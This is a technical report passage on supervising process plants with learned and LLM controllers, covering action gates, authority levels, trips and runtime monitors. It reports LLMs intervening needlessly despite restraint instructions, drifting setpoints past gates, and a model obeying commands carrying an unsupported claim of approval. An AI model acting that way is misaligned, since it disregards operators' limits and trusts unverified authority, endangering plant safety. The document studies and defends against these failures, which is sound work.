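A plant should keep the gate even if the policy seems to have learned the limits. Engineers can run the policy in a simulator with the gate disabled to see how much it depends on the gate. If the policy often breaks limits in that test, the risk analysis should assume that any failure or bypass of the gate will immediately place demands on the trip.

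### Why the plant still needs its trip

A gate and a trip can use the same inequality, but the gate can correct only the learned controller's commands. It cannot make up for a jammed control valve or a stuck level transmitter, so the plant still needs the trip's separate valve and sensor.

Suppose overfills start once a year on average, and faulty transmitters or valves cause 30% of them. Even a perfect gate would leave those 0.3 a year for the operators and the trip to stop. It would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent the other 0.7.

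The vessel's risk analysis gives no separate credit to a gate in the ordinary control system, so an owner might prefer to put the selector's two lines in the safety system's logic solver. They would then need an independent sensor and valve, and would be developed to IEC 61511. The result would in effect be a second trip with a lower limit. A predictive filter would be much harder to qualify, because engineers would have to justify its plant model and optimisation program as well as its hardware.

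## Giving a language model authority over setpoints

An LLM supervisor has little to do on a single vessel. It is easier to justify in a plant with dozens of interacting loops, where operators currently decide which setpoints to change after a fault. Several groups tested LLMs in this role in 2026, nearly always in simulation.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating LLM advice in industry, distinguishes three levels of authority. At A0, the LLM may only explain, recommend and escalate. At A1, it may propose limited corrections for a person to approve. At A2, it may act without approval each time, but only within a fixed set of actions and limits. Bad data or a process upset can lower the level during operation, but the LLM cannot raise it by arguing that the situation requires more authority.

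### A short list of permitted actions

In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) gave LLMs A2 authority over the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. A recycle stream links the plant's reactor, separator and stripper (a column that removes leftover reactants from the product). The plant trips if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if the liquid level in any of the three vessels gets too high or too low.

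A program called the LLM whenever a new alarm sounded and otherwise every two hours, at most 12 times in a 48-hour run. Each time, the LLM chose a diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action:

- change one of nine setpoints
- switch on one of two groups of ready-made control loops
- start one of four written procedures, such as a 25% cut in production
- do nothing
- shut the plant down in an orderly way.

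The LLM could not move a valve directly, but it could switch on two groups of loops from the plant's full conventional control. One group corrects the mix of reactants, and the other cuts production as the reactor nears its pressure limit. Alhazmi switched both off at the start of every LLM run, because real plants often have analysers out of service or advanced loops in manual. The LLM could therefore rescue many runs by switching on loops that engineers had already designed.

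Every action had to pass two checks. Fixed rules covered the range and size of a setpoint change, the time since the last change and the number of actions already used. For setpoint changes and loop switches, a simulator then ran the plant for 6 hours with the action and 6 hours without it. The gate rejected the action if

- it caused a trip that doing nothing would avoid
- it brought a trip forward by more than 0.1 hours
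- it left less than 25 kPa below the pressure limit, and at least 1 kPa less than doing nothing would
- it left less than 3 °C below the temperature limit, and at least 1 °C less than doing nothing would.

Comparing an action with doing nothing is useful in an upset. If the plant is already heading for a trip, a gate that required a trip-free forecast might reject an action that would delay the trip and give operators more time. After a rejection, the LLM could try once more. If that attempt was also rejected, the plant continued unchanged.

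A list of permitted actions can also include actions that are wrong for the situation. Vyas and colleagues simulated a mixing plant with a worn main pump, in which one LLM chose a recovery path and another chose the equipment to switch on. GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the path required, but it often added the main pump. Of its 184 commands in this scenario, 71 were unwanted additions. A program could have prevented them by offering the model only the equipment on the chosen path.

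### Current state from validated sources

The command "Open inlet valve for filling" is safe when a tank is 50% full and unsafe when it is 96% full. Taukoor and colleagues used this command and 14 others to test whether LLMs can tell such cases apart.

They begin by proving that no filter can reliably decide whether to deny a command from its text alone. The same command should be denied when the tank is nearly full and allowed when it is half full, but the filter receives identical input in both cases. If it always gives the same answer to the same text, it is wrong in one of them. If it answers at random and denies the command with probability q, it is right with probability q for the nearly full tank and 1 − q for the half-full one. The expected number of right answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2, whatever the value of q. The proof does not depend on the model's size or training, so it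 also applies to stronger LLMs.

The table gives the number of pairs, out of 15, in which each model answered both cases correctly.

| Model | Command only | With the safety rules | With the rules and the machine's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The three successes without state came from random variation between repeated answers. Supplying the state makes a correct decision possible but does not guarantee one, and Llama 3.1 still denied 94% of the cases. The models and the test were small, so the scores are weak evidence of how reliable larger models would be.

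Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading here. Without state, Mistral Small denied everything and was right in 33 of 50 cases, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and was right in 17. Their scores differed only because 33 of the cases were unsafe, and neither model distinguished those from the safe ones.

The state also has to come from instruments rather than from the message. In another test, Mistral 7B translated typed commands into controller changes. An instruction to refuse unsafe requests stopped 23 of the 30 out-of-range changes it had previously proposed, but none of ten changes whose commands included an unsupported claim of approval. On the vessel, an LLM might receive a shift note stating that the level transmitter reads 0.5 m too high. If it relied on the note, it could dismiss a real high level. The action gate should use the transmitter's reading until a technician has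 recalibrated the transmitter. It should also read the level again just before writing the setpoint, since the level may have changed while the LLM was computing.

Correct information can still be hard for an LLM to use. Alhazmi's first summary of the plant listed the setpoint for product grade next to the measured value. When the grade had to be cut from 54% to 40%, Claude Sonnet 5 did nothing in all three attempts, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. With a revised summary that included the difference between the two numbers, the LLM switched on the composition loops every time, and the error fell to 0.2 points. The program that prepares the LLM's input therefore needs the same testing and version control as the rest of the control system.

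### Trips, production and diagnosis

Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios, each with three patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs per configuration. In 15 runs, the plant would stay within its limits without help. In another 15, the reduced conventional control, with both groups of loops off, would let the reactor trip on high pressure. In the other nine, the reduced control could not reach a new product grade.

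| Configuration | Trips in 39 runs | Needless action in 15 runs | Final diagnosis correct in 39 runs | Mean production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced conventional control | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine-rule script | 0 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
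| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

All four LLM configurations did far better than the reduced control. But full conventional control also avoided every trip, and the plant produced 6 to 12% less under the LLMs than under full control. In the 15 runs that would otherwise have tripped, Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort fed the plant about 19% less raw material than full control. This lowered the average peak pressure by only 23 kPa, and both averages were already about 200 kPa below the trip pressure.

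The script had the same summary, actions and checks as the LLMs. Its nine rules came from general alarm practice and contained nothing specific to the scenarios. It also avoided every trip, so avoiding trips in this test did not require an LLM's reasoning.

Trips alone are also a poor measure of control. In 64 further scenarios without LLMs, the script kept the plant running in 191 of 192 runs, two more than full conventional control. But under the script, the plant was outside its operating constraints for about 11 times as many steps, and the script intervened in 78 of the 135 runs that needed no intervention.

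The LLMs clearly beat the script at diagnosis, but their answers were often slow to settle. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort had the right diagnosis in 10 of 39 runs at its first decision and in 26 at its last. In 22 runs it reached the right diagnosis and kept it.

The simulation gate contributed almost nothing to these results. In 468 decisions by Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, the gate rejected no actions and the fixed rules rejected three slightly oversized steps. Alhazmi repeated the 39 runs without the gate and then without any checks, and still had no trips. For this model, the short list of actions seems to have mattered more than the screening. The other models had between 10 and 27 rejections each, so this may not hold for them.

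### Acting when the plant needs no help

Across the four configurations, the LLMs intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the plant needed no help. They did so even though the prompt contained an instruction to show restraint and the summary included an exact 6-hour forecast of what would happen if nobody intervened. Only one of the 40 interventions led to a trip, but needless changes still disturb the plant and can reduce production.

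Alhazmi therefore recommends using a program to enforce restraint. On the vessel, the program could forecast the level with the present setpoint and ignore the LLM's requests as long as the forecast level stays below 8.5 m and returns to its target.

In a pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, the plant ran without an operator taking over 41% of the time with a cautious program of this kind, down from 100% without it. A plant that installs one should check that operators can handle the extra work, which will tend to come during upsets.

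### Reaching a specification and holding it

Rosenthal also found that an LLM can do harm when the right decision is to leave the setpoints alone. The study compared four configurations on a simulated 40-stage distillation column: PID control, MPC with a linear model and fixed tuning, an LLM setting the targets for the MPC, and the same LLM behind a simulation gate. The LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed purity targets for the column's top and bottom products every 5 minutes.

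One test started the column away from its usual operating point and measured how well each configuration brought it to specification. The other started it on specification and disturbed the feed. Each run's score is its control error summed over time, and the table gives the 95th percentile of these scores to show how the configurations did in their poor runs.

| Test | MPC alone | LLM above the MPC, no gate |
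|---|---|---|
| Reach the specification | 162 | 59 |
| Reject a feed disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The LLM cut the error by 64% in the first test and made it ten times as large in the second. Rosenthal attributes the gain to the MPC's linear model fitting badly far from its usual operating point, where an LLM can help by choosing different targets for the MPC. After a small feed disturbance, the linear model fits well and the MPC needs only a steady target.

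The LLM's advantage is less certain than its loss on feed disturbances. About half of DeepSeek's 800 runs in the first test failed to finish, as did 767 of 800 with a second model, Nemotron 3 Super. Rosenthal did not try an MPC with a nonlinear model or with tuning that changes with the operating point, either of which might have removed the LLM's advantage. Nemotron also lost to the MPC on feed disturbances, though its error was only about twice the MPC's.

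### Sequences that pass every check

All three trips in Alhazmi's LLM runs came from the liquid level in the stripper. Each resulted from the cumulative effect of actions that were individually acceptable.

- **Wrong diagnosis.** Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort mistook a feed problem for a sticking valve. It changed vessel-level setpoints four times before switching on the composition loops, and the stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model diagnosed the problem correctly in the same scenario and kept the plant running.
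- **Needless action.** GLM-5.2 took five actions in less than six hours during a disturbance that would have settled by itself. The levels began to swing, and the stripper ran low after 16.5 hours.
- **Abandoned diagnosis.** GLM-5.2 correctly identified a feed problem, then half an hour later switched to a fault that did not exist. The setpoint changes that followed overfilled the stripper after 22 hours.

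Alhazmi reports no rejected actions in any of these runs, but elsewhere in the paper places the study's only two simulation vetoes in the first run. Either way, every action that reached the plant had passed both checks.

The gate missed the danger because it simulated one action at a time, and only 6 hours ahead. Suppose each setpoint change eventually adds 0.4 m of liquid to a downstream tank with 1 m of room, and the liquid takes 10 hours to arrive. Three changes made an hour apart would each pass a 6-hour simulation, but the tank would overflow about 12 hours after the first change. A longer simulation would catch this case but not every harmful sequence, because it can't include the LLM's future requests.

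In Rosenthal's column, after a 20% rise in feed at one operating point, the LLM treated the drifting purity as its new target in 6 of 10 runs and kept moving the target to match. Each early step looked harmless over the gate's 30-minute window. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted target, which it used as its fallback, had drifted too. The gate reduced the median error from 6.40 to 0.49 but did not return the column to specification within the hour.

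It worked better to add one instruction to the prompt settling whether the LLM should hold the specification or follow the plant. The drift disappeared in ten new runs, and the median error was 0.13. This result covers one model and one disturbance, so a plant should not rely on the wording alone. A gate could also limit how far a target may move from the original specification, rather than from the previous target, so that small steps could not add up to a large drift.

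Alhazmi suggests further checks on sequences. A program can reject quick reversals of a setpoint and require new evidence before the LLM abandons a confirmed diagnosis. It can also compare measured levels with those predicted from earlier actions. If the two diverge, control should pass to an operator or, as in a Simplex design, to a fixed fallback.

### A specification on a safety limit

Rosenthal's gate tests each 30-minute simulation against nine constraints. They cover the purity of both products, the liquid held at the top and bottom of the column, physically possible compositions and flows, and the range of the actuators.

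The upper limit on the purity of the top product caused 534 of the gate's 590 interventions. Both the limit and the specification were 0.99, but after most feed disturbances the MPC settled at a purity between 0.990036 and 0.99063. The gate tolerated an excess of only 0.000001, to allow for numerical error, so it predicted a violation even when the LLM proposed the specification itself as the setpoint.

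In 221 of the 590 interventions, the gate rejected the specification and replaced it with the same value, so nothing changed. In 318, it replaced a worse proposal. The other 51 ended the run because the gate rejected the first proposal and had no earlier accepted target to use instead. Fifty of these were at one operating point with a low feed rate, where no run got past its first decision.

At the normal operating point, the limit improved control by accident. For three of the four feed disturbances, the gate blocked 110 of 120 proposals and held the specification, so the LLM had no influence after its first decision. The error was no higher than without the gate. When the feed fell by 20%, for instance, the gate lowered the median error from 0.198 to 0.061. Many blocked actions could therefore mean that the gate is stopping a poor supervisor, that the gate's limits are badly placed, or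 both.

Rosenthal proposes moving the specification inside the limit but did not test this. A specification of 0.989 would leave a margin of 0.001, more than the largest excess in these runs. A quality target might also be enough in place of a safety gate, because a product that is slightly too pure wastes energy but is not normally dangerous.

### Separate models for reasoning and screening

In Alhazmi's experiment, the LLM could use a simulator to predict what an action would do, and the gate used the same simulator to check the action. The simulator started from the plant's exact state and included the actual disturbance, unlike any simulator available to a real plant. Alhazmi chose this setup so that any failure would come from the LLM's decisions or the gate's design, not from a poor forecast.

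If the shared model is wrong, the gate is likely to accept the mistakes that the model leads the LLM to make. Suppose deposits have halved a reactor's cooling, but the model assumes clean surfaces. The LLM uses the simulator to test a higher production rate, the simulator predicts a safe temperature, and the gate repeats the calculation and approves the change. A gate with a separately developed model, or with simple limits on measured temperature and cooling flow, is more likely to reject the change.

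An LLM's own forecasts are a poor substitute. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) examined how LLMs predicted the temperature of two small heaters. Some predictions ignored heat losses, and others calculated the whole interval in a single step. After 30 seconds, the forecast was 3.3 degrees too high. A second LLM that judges the first one's actions may make the same errors.

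### Judging the action apart from the diagnosis

Suppose an LLM correctly diagnoses a partly blocked vessel outlet and proposes a setpoint of 5.5 m. The gate should still reject the setpoint because it is below the permitted range of 6.0 to 8.0 m. If the LLM cannot distinguish a blocked outlet from a faulty transmitter, a request for an operator to check is sensible even though the diagnosis is incomplete.

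ADMITBench scores the two separately. The LLM's answer becomes a structured record of the proposed action, the evidence for it, the authority it needs and the way to reverse it. Five checks follow:

1. The record is complete and refers to real equipment.
2. The evidence is valid, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. The LLM has understood the hazard well enough to justify the action, or has passed the decision to someone else.
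4. The procedure and the LLM's authority permit the action.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

ADMITBench gives no score to an action that fails any check, so that good marks elsewhere can't hide a dangerous result. Its weights are 0.15 for evidence, 0.15 for hazard, 0.20 for permission, 0.30 for consequences and 0.20 for usefulness. With a plain weighted average, an action with zero on consequences and perfect marks on everything else would score 0.70.

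Holding, verifying and escalating all count as valid actions. In one distillation case, the LLM lacks the authority to act, and escalating is the only acceptable response. Misra and colleagues have published two example plants from their own project but no LLM scores. They also warn that a pass means only that one action satisfied one plant's written rules, so the verdict is wrong if those rules are wrong.

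### Unforeseen faults or better conventional control

The main argument for LLM supervision is that engineers cannot write a rule for every fault. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators still handle most recoveries outside the predefined logic. They combine alarms, procedures, drawings and trends, often under time pressure. An LLM can read this material without anyone first turning it into rules, and it can give operators a reason for its proposal.

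Some results support this. In the fault-recovery study with the mixing plant, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 mixing runs and in 28 of 30 runs on a simulated reactor with faults in its cooling or pump. When deposits reduced the cooling, for example, a successful plan cut the feed so that the reaction produced less heat. With the cooling valve stuck almost closed, the model succeeded in all ten runs but typically needed about two corrections from the checking program. The older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten, and a fixed fallback took over in the other six. In the later plant simulation by Vyas and Mercangöz, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop without an LLM, for a total loss of $399,000. Three LLMs with checks on their actions each recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of this.

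But these experiments did not test unforeseen faults. In the fault-recovery study, a monitoring program identified the fault for the LLM, and the simulator could check a plan only for faults that someone had modelled in advance. A simulation gate is therefore least reliable for unforeseen faults, where an LLM might be most useful. For these faults, the LLM should probably have authority to advise or to move the plant to a known safe condition, but not to try a new operating point.

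The experiments that included better conventional control strongly support it. Full conventional control on the Tennessee Eastman process had no trips, no needless actions and the highest production. An accurate diagnosis was often unnecessary. Alhazmi trained a conventional classifier that identified the fault correctly about half the time. Fixed responses to its diagnoses still avoided every trip in 16 test scenarios, because the loops that cut production near the pressure limit help with most faults. On Rosenthal's column, an LLM placed directly above the PID loops did worse in all four feed disturbances than the same loops with fixed setpoints.

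A plant with advanced loops in manual should therefore find out why and restore them before it gives an LLM the authority to switch them on. The LLM can still help an operator diagnose faults at level A0. For plants that want to go further, Rosenthal proposes that the MPC run the plant by default and that the program call the LLM only when conditions are far from those that the MPC's model fits. Nobody has tested this arrangement on the column yet.

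A rare physical test also favoured conventional control. On the rig with two small heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03, against 0.76 for PID, and took an average of 34 seconds to reach a decision. When a checking program required a revision, the heaters stayed on and the temperatures moved away from those the LLM had predicted, which led to more revisions and longer delays. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may make better decisions, but the process will still keep changing while any supervisor revises its answer, and a fast reaction might not allow time for even one revision.

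## Monitoring the controller and the plant in operation

An action gate checks a command before it reaches the plant. A runtime monitor checks whether commands keep arriving and whether the plant and its instruments then behave as expected. Engineers call this runtime verification when the monitor checks the system against written requirements. Unlike a proof, it covers only what has happened so far, so it can detect a fault only after the fault affects something the monitor measures.

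Every monitor misses some faults. The thresholds in the table are examples for the vessel.

| Monitor | Alarm condition | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | No new inflow command for 6 minutes | A wrong command that arrives on time |
| Sensor voting | One of three level readings is more than 0.1 m from the middle one | Foam that misleads all three sensors |
| Mass balance | The level change over 5 minutes differs by more than 0.06 m from what the flow meters imply | A jammed control valve, because the meters record the extra flow |
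| Temporal rule | The level was above 8.5 m 5 minutes ago and has stayed above it since | A transmitter stuck at 7.0 m |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The combination of readings is unlike the training data | A wrong command in familiar conditions |
| Predicted response | The level is more than 0.1 m from the forecast made at the last decision | A harmful command whose effect the forecast predicts correctly |

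### Late outputs, bad sensors and unexpected responses

A watchdog is a timer that a program must keep resetting. In guidance to the first edition of IEC 61511, IEC (2003) describes an external watchdog for a logic solver. The program switches one of its outputs on and off, and the watchdog stays energised only if it detects at least one change per set interval, for example one second. If the output freezes on or off, the watchdog de-energises and can raise an alarm or shut the process down. Logic solvers also contain internal watchdogs, but these can fail from the same cause as the processor and may not monitor the application program.

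For a learned controller, the watchdog's pulse should come from the code that completes each calculation, because a separate program could keep sending pulses after the policy had crashed. The watchdog should also check the age of the readings, since the controller may calculate a new command from an hour-old level reading.

With three level transmitters, the controller can use the middle reading, so a single faulty transmitter has little effect. If the readings are 8.1, 8.1 and 7.0 m, the controller uses 8.1 m and the monitor reports the third transmitter. With only two transmitters, the monitor could detect a disagreement but could not tell which one was wrong. Plausibility checks also help. The level cannot rise faster than 0.1 m per minute, so a jump of 0.5 m in a minute suggests an instrument fault. A reading that stays exactly constant for an hour is also suspicious, because real measurements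 contain noise.

A mass balance compares readings from different kinds of instrument. Suppose the level should have risen by 0.30 m in 5 minutes based on the flow meter readings, but the level transmitter shows a rise of 0.05 m. The difference, called the residual, is −0.25 m. If noise normally gives the residual a standard deviation of 0.02 m, an alarm set at three standard deviations easily detects the discrepancy.

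Alhazmi supplied similar residuals to the LLM supervisors on the Tennessee Eastman process. For two linked measurements, such as pressures in the same gas loop, the program subtracts their initial difference from their current one and reports the result only if it exceeds two standard deviations. The subtraction removes a harmless calibration offset, but it also hides any fault present from the start. Normal noise exceeds two standard deviations in about 5% of checks, which is tolerable for background information but far too high a rate for an alarm.

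To detect a jammed valve, a monitor must forecast the level from the controller's command rather than from the measured flow. If the controller requests a rise of 0.02 m per minute but the jammed valve lets the level rise by 0.08 m per minute, the level will be 0.3 m above the forecast after 5 minutes. Alhazmi's program compares predicted and observed responses one and two hours after an action. These intervals suit slow effects across a large plant, but the vessel could overflow long before the first comparison.

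### Scoring rules about time

Signal temporal logic adds measured values and time limits to the temporal logic that model checkers use. It also gives a robustness score, which shows how close the plant came to breaking a rule. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a tool that calculates these scores during operation.

For the rule "the level is always at or below 8.5 m", the score is the smallest distance below the limit in a run. A run that peaks at 8.3 m scores +0.2, and one that peaks at 8.6 m scores −0.1. If the weekly score falls from +0.4 to +0.1, engineers can investigate before the level exceeds the limit.

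Rules can also set deadlines:

G (Level > 8.5 → F[0,5] Level ≤ 8.5)

This means that whenever the level is above the 8.5 m limit, it must return to the limit within 5 minutes. "Always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" takes the highest. If the level falls steadily from 8.60 to 8.51 m over 5 minutes, the closest it comes is 0.01 m above the limit, so the score for the start of those 5 minutes is −0.01.

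The monitor needs all 5 minutes of readings to calculate this score. RTAMT therefore converts the rule into one about the past and evaluates it at the end of the period. The result is correct but may come too late, because a level rising at the fastest rate goes from 8.5 m to the trip at 9.0 m in the same 5 minutes. An early warning should use only present and past readings, for example "the level is above 8.3 m and has risen for the last minute".

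As in model checking, a rule can pass vacuously. If the transmitter sticks at 7.0 m, a rule that the trip valve must close within a minute of a high level never fails. Yamaguchi and colleagues support an extended logic that distinguishes inputs from outputs and gives an infinite output score in such cases, so engineers can tell an untested rule from a satisfied one.

### A time budget for the trip

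Process safety time is the time available to prevent an accident, but engineers measure it from different starting points. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note on safety instrumented functions, measures it from the trip point. The IEC definition, quoted in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025), measures it from the original failure. If the vessel's control valve jams open at 7.0 m, the process safety time is 30 minutes by the IEC definition, but only the last 10 of those minutes remain after the trip point.

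A common rule gives the safety function half of the time after the trip point, which is 5 minutes for the vessel. A reasonable budget would be:

| Part of the trip | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Level sensor | 10 s |
| Logic solver | 1 s |
| Valve | 30 s |
| **Total** | **41 s** |

The refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) gives a typical range of 0.5 to 2 seconds per inch, so the valve's 30 seconds would cover a slow 12-inch valve. The level rises about 0.07 m in 41 seconds, so it stops near 9.07 m.

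Dearden calls the 50% rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores how the equipment ages. The rule allows response times to grow by about 7% a year, which doubles them over ten years. If the vessel's sensor and valve both slow down this much, the trip takes 81 seconds. If the sensor also reads 0.1 m low, the trip starts a minute late, for a total of 2 minutes 21 seconds, which is still well within the budget.

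The learned controller could not meet the time budget. If the level passes 9.0 m just after a decision, the controller waits almost 5 minutes before it acts again. The equipment takes another 41 seconds, so the total delay is almost 5 minutes 41 seconds and the level reaches 9.57 m. Alhazmi's LLM supervisors were slower still, with at least 15 minutes between decisions and a further 3 minutes before an action took effect. At the fastest rise, the vessel would overflow 8 minutes before such an action took effect.

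Some equipment allows much less time than the vessel. In *Process Safety Time (PST)*, a presentation from Chevron Thailand, Soponpalarom (2026) describes a gas separator for which the available time is 5.5 seconds by a simple calculation and 15.3 seconds by dynamic simulation. A 41-second trip would be too slow for it. Soponpalarom also reports several cases in which the safeguard needed more time than the process allowed, and warns that changes in operation can invalidate the original assumptions. A learned controller could invalidate them by finding a way to run the plant faster, so engineers should recalculate the available time whenever the controller's permitted flow rates increase.

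### The cost of false alarms

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces many false alarms when a monitor checks often. A monitor that checks the vessel every 5 minutes makes 105,120 checks a year, so it raises about 105 false alarms if the checks are independent. If the learned controller starts one overfill a year, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. Ten such monitors would raise nearly three false alarms a day. Operators would soon start to ignore the alarms, or ask someone to disable the monitors or raise their thresholds.

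Voting can reduce false alarms. If three monitors make independent errors and at least two must agree to raise an alarm, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.3 a year. The effect on detection depends on how good the monitors are. If each independently detects 80% of faults, voting raises detection to 90%, but if each detects 30%, voting lowers it to 22%.

Requiring two alarms in a row from one monitor would reduce the false alarms to about 0.1 a year, again assuming independence. It would also delay each alarm by 5 minutes, during which the level can rise by 0.5 m. The reduction may be much smaller in practice, because the causes of false alarms tend to persist. If a cold night distorts a flow reading for an hour, the monitor may raise 12 false alarms in succession, and requiring a second alarm would remove very few of them.

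A trip can safely include a delay if engineers count it in the time budget. Gould describes a steam system at a British refinery, where losing the cooling spray could overheat a downstream pipe. The design has an immediate trip at a steam temperature of 400 °C and another at 280 °C that waits 5 minutes to give ordinary control time to recover from a milder failure. PTQ reports that in a simulation of the milder failure, which assumed no recovery or helpful control action, 72 seconds remained after the delay. The trip was estimated to take 15 to 60 seconds to respond.

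### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A range check on each reading is a poor test of whether a controller was trained on similar conditions. The vessel's policy may have been trained on levels up to 8.5 m and on every outflow from zero to the maximum, but never on a high level with no outflow. That combination would pass the check, because each reading is within its range. ISO/IEC warns that simple limits are unlikely to find such gaps when there are many inputs.

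Many detectors learn how normal readings relate to each other. One example is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs familiar combinations of readings well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar combination.

In *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) compared five detectors on simulated faults in the Tennessee Eastman process. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the detectors on four faults. The LSTM is a neural network for sequences, and the linear ensemble predicts each variable from all the others.

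| Fault | Limits on each sensor | Autoencoder | LSTM | Linear ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling water temperature (fault 4) | 87.1 | 85.9 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Condenser cooling water temperature | 41.0 | 65.7 | 28.6 | 99.7 |
| Temperature of feed C | 49.3 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 66.1 |
| Unknown (fault 19) | 42.3 | 10.4 | 22.8 | 69.4 |

The linear ensemble's accuracy was at least 89% on 12 of the 17 faults compared and between 65% and 70% on the other five. Accuracy reflects both missed faults and false alarms, so these figures are not detection rates. The alarm threshold was three standard deviations above the average error, which Ammar Khodja and colleagues equate with 99.73% confidence. With one check every 3 minutes, as in their data, that confidence level would mean about 470 false alarms a year.

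The comparison leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15, which researchers widely regard as undetectable. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) includes all 20 faults and reports an average ROC-AUC of about 0.77. ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random faulty case a higher score than a random normal one, and guessing would give 0.5.

Detection rates measured on a simulator may not carry over to a real plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real sodium thermal-hydraulic facility. Blakely added disturbances that imitated cyberattacks, such as slow sensor drift or replayed readings, to recordings of normal operation. On the simulator, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and disturbances that stayed within each sensor's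 permitted range, the classical detectors caught every case of six of the seven disturbance types. The neural detectors caught at least 89% of cases for only two types. On the real data, detection rates changed unevenly, and the neural detectors did worst. Detectors that ranked well on one process tended to rank well on the other, so a simulator can help engineers choose a detector, but they need data from their own plant to estimate its detection rate there.

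Detection delay matters as much as accuracy for the vessel, but Ammar Khodja and colleagues do not report it. Their best method for identifying faults, which is 99% accurate, reads each sequence both forwards and backwards, so in live operation it would have to wait for the later readings. The graph network uses windows of 50 samples, which cover two and a half hours at the usual 3-minute interval, so the first faulty readings make up only a small part of the window. *Causality-informed Anomaly Detection in Partially Observable Sensor Networks* (2025) measures average delays on Tennessee Eastman data, but only for artificial shifts in randomly chosen variables. Delays for real faults, which may develop gradually, could be quite different.

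A planned change in product mix can also look like a fault. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) simulates a change from equal amounts of two products to a 90/10 ratio, which alters the normal flows, pressures and temperatures. A detector trained only on the equal mix could raise false alarms after the change. One trained on both mixes might instead miss a fault whose readings would be normal for the other mix. The detector should therefore receive the current production mode as an input.

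### Enforcing rules outside the PLC

A runtime enforcer both checks and corrects outputs. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) place one on separate hardware between each PLC and the plant. The enforcer lets correct outputs through, but if the PLC breaks a rule, it blocks the remaining outputs for that scan and sends a permitted sequence instead. Lanotte and colleagues prove that the enforcer never changes a correct run, never lets an incorrect one through, and does not leave the controller stuck if the rules and the controller have compatible timing.

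The method was tested on a simulated water treatment plant with three PLCs and five kinds of malware. In one attack, the first PLC did not close a valve when the second requested it. The original rules did not require it to, so a tank overflowed even though the enforcers worked as designed. Adding a rule that the valve must close in the same scan as the request prevented the overflow.

Another attack opened and closed a valve rapidly while the water level stayed normal. A level monitor would not have detected this, but a rule against reversing the valve within 10 seconds stopped it. The enforcers added negligible delay.

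The same approach could work for a learned controller, because the rules apply to its outputs and not to how it calculates them. However, the enforcers depend on trustworthy sensor readings, and Lanotte and colleagues warn that measurement noise could trigger wrong corrections. Their rules also use discrete signals such as "high" and "low". *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) addresses systems that combine discrete steps with continuous quantities.

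### When a monitor needs a SIL

A monitor needs a SIL if the risk analysis relies on it to reduce risk by more than the factor of ten allowed for ordinary control. If the vessel's owner wanted a monitor to stop 49 out of 50 overfills, engineers would have to develop its sensor, logic and valve together as a SIL 1 safety function.

The same applies if the trip's reliability depends on the monitor. Suppose an engineer lowers the single-channel trip's PFD from 0.0044 to 0.0022 because a monitor reveals half of the hidden failures immediately. If the monitor stops working, the PFD returns to 0.0044 without anyone noticing. The monitor is therefore part of the safety system, and its developers must meet the corresponding requirements.

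A learned monitor is acceptable if the plant meets its risk target without it. ISO/IEC's usage level C includes techniques that reduce risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. The monitor must not be able to block the trip or silence an alarm credited in the analysis. The response to its false alarms must also be harmless. If each false alarm switches the vessel to its fallback controller, the 105 unnecessary switches a year could cause more trouble than the monitor prevents.

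ISO/IEC also asks developers to justify how independent a learned monitor is from the controller. A detector of unfamiliar inputs has to use the controller's training data, because it looks for conditions that the data do not cover. A monitor that checks the controller's commands should use separate data, or it may learn the same mistakes. The controller's own confidence is weak evidence that its commands are correct, since neural networks can be highly confident and wrong. Engineers can inspect the coefficients of a simpler detector, so it is the better choice when it works as well, as the linear ensemble did on most of the Tennessee Eastman faults.

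## Moving from simulator to closed loop, and what each trial proves

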